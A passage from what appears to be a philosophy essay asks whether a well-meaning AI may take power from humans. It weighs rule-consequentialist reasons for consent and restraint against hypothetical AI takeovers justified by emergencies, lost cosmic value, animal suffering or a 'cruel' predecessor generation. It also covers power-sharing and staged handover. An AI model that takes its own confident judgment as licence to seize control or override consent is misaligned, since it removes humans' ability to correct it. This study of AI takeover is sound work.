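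These objections are hard to answer from within act consequentialism. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker says it may be a problem to tell people to decide by rules while denying that rules determine what is right. But an AI could accept that tension. If it was right, had excellent evidence that it was, and could be sure its takeover would not influence later generations, breaking the rule would have better results than keeping it. The rule could then restrain the AI only if it accepted rule consequentialism. In every other case, the possible effect on later generations matters, so the argument still needs premise 2. A takeover may set an example for generations that judge badly, or be evidence of what similar reasoners will do.

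Emergencies are another possible exception. Brad Hooker thinks the best moral code would include an overriding duty to prevent disasters. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, examines the objection that this duty is too vague. An AI might claim that any delay in creating trillions of happy lives is a disaster. But if missing a large improvement counted as a disaster, every generation that believed itself superior could invoke the duty, and the rule of honoring predecessors would protect nobody.

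### Delay, defiance and bad predecessors

Persuading humans could take decades or centuries. At the lower estimate in the previous section, a thousand years of delay would mean losing one part in 5 million of the reachable universe. If a lasting mistake would waste everything, the wait is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of such a mistake by more than one in 5 million.

Delay is harder to justify to those who are suffering now. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10 and gave caged hens −8 and −7. A benevolent AI could object that every year spent asking for permission is another year of suffering for the hens. But it could help them without replacing humans, for instance by selling a cheaper substitute for eggs or buying the farms. Even closing the farms by force would take far less from people than their lives and everything they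 own. A worse present world strengthens the case for change, but most changes don't require removing humans.

A ruthless successor will ignore the rule of consent whatever earlier generations did. The rule is more likely to influence successors that mean well but are mistaken. If it prevents half of the mistaken takeovers, the chance of one at each succession falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance of ten successions without one rises from 35% to 60%. Rule consequentialists generally assume that some people will never accept the rules, which is why their codes include punishments. Similarly, an accepted rule of consent would give other AIs a shared reason to oppose a generation that took power by force. If every later generation were ruthless, following the rule would set no useful example, and the AI's only remaining reason for restraint would be doubt about its own judgment.

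The hardest case is a predecessor that really is bad. A cruel generation would refuse to give up power, and the rule that stops mistaken takeovers would also stop anyone from correcting its cruelty. The rule therefore needs an exception for predecessors doing grave harm to others, but mistaken successors will be tempted to abuse it. One way to limit the abuse is to let the successor do only what is necessary to stop the harm. It could take away a cruel generation's weapons and prisons but would have to leave its members alive, with enough to live on. A successor that wanted everything humans owned would then gain little by falsely accusing them of cruelty.

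This restriction would make some mistakes less serious, but it would not settle who decides what counts as grave harm. Humans who saw eating meat as ordinary and AIs that saw it as an atrocity could both sincerely claim to follow the rule.

### Peaceful succession without human rule

Like the self-interested arguments, the argument from error gives an AI reason to protect humans only because they are predecessors. Some consequentialists say that to have a moral right is to be protected by whatever social practices best promote the general good. In that sense humans could have a right to be honored, but it would rest on the good that comes from protecting predecessors in general, and humans would lose it if that practice stopped doing good.

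The argument also doesn't imply that humans should stay in charge. Humans who refused to ever share power might be making as serious a mistake as an AI that took it too soon. In *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton expects ordinary humans to become less important, and wants legal, political and cultural arrangements for sharing power with AIs. He warns that keeping superintelligent AIs as slaves would turn them into adversaries. In *The future of AI*, he favors decentralized cooperation over central control based on fear. AIs could mostly run the world and still honor everyone in it, just as citizens can lose an election and keep their homes.

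Carlsmith separates the danger that AIs will kill everyone from the danger that the future will have little value. Honoring humans would prevent the killing, but the AIs might still do nothing worthwhile with the rest of the universe. To ensure a valuable future, humans would have to influence the AIs' values or retain some power over their actions.

Timing matters for the same reason, because consent is a much better check while humans can still say no. Carlsmith doubts that laws will go on protecting humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. A benevolent AI might still ask for consent then, but people who know they can't refuse may tell it what they think it wants to hear, and it would learn little about whether it was wrong. Humans who can still refuse could hand over power in stages, giving AIs authority over one area, seeing how they use it, and taking it back if the results are bad.
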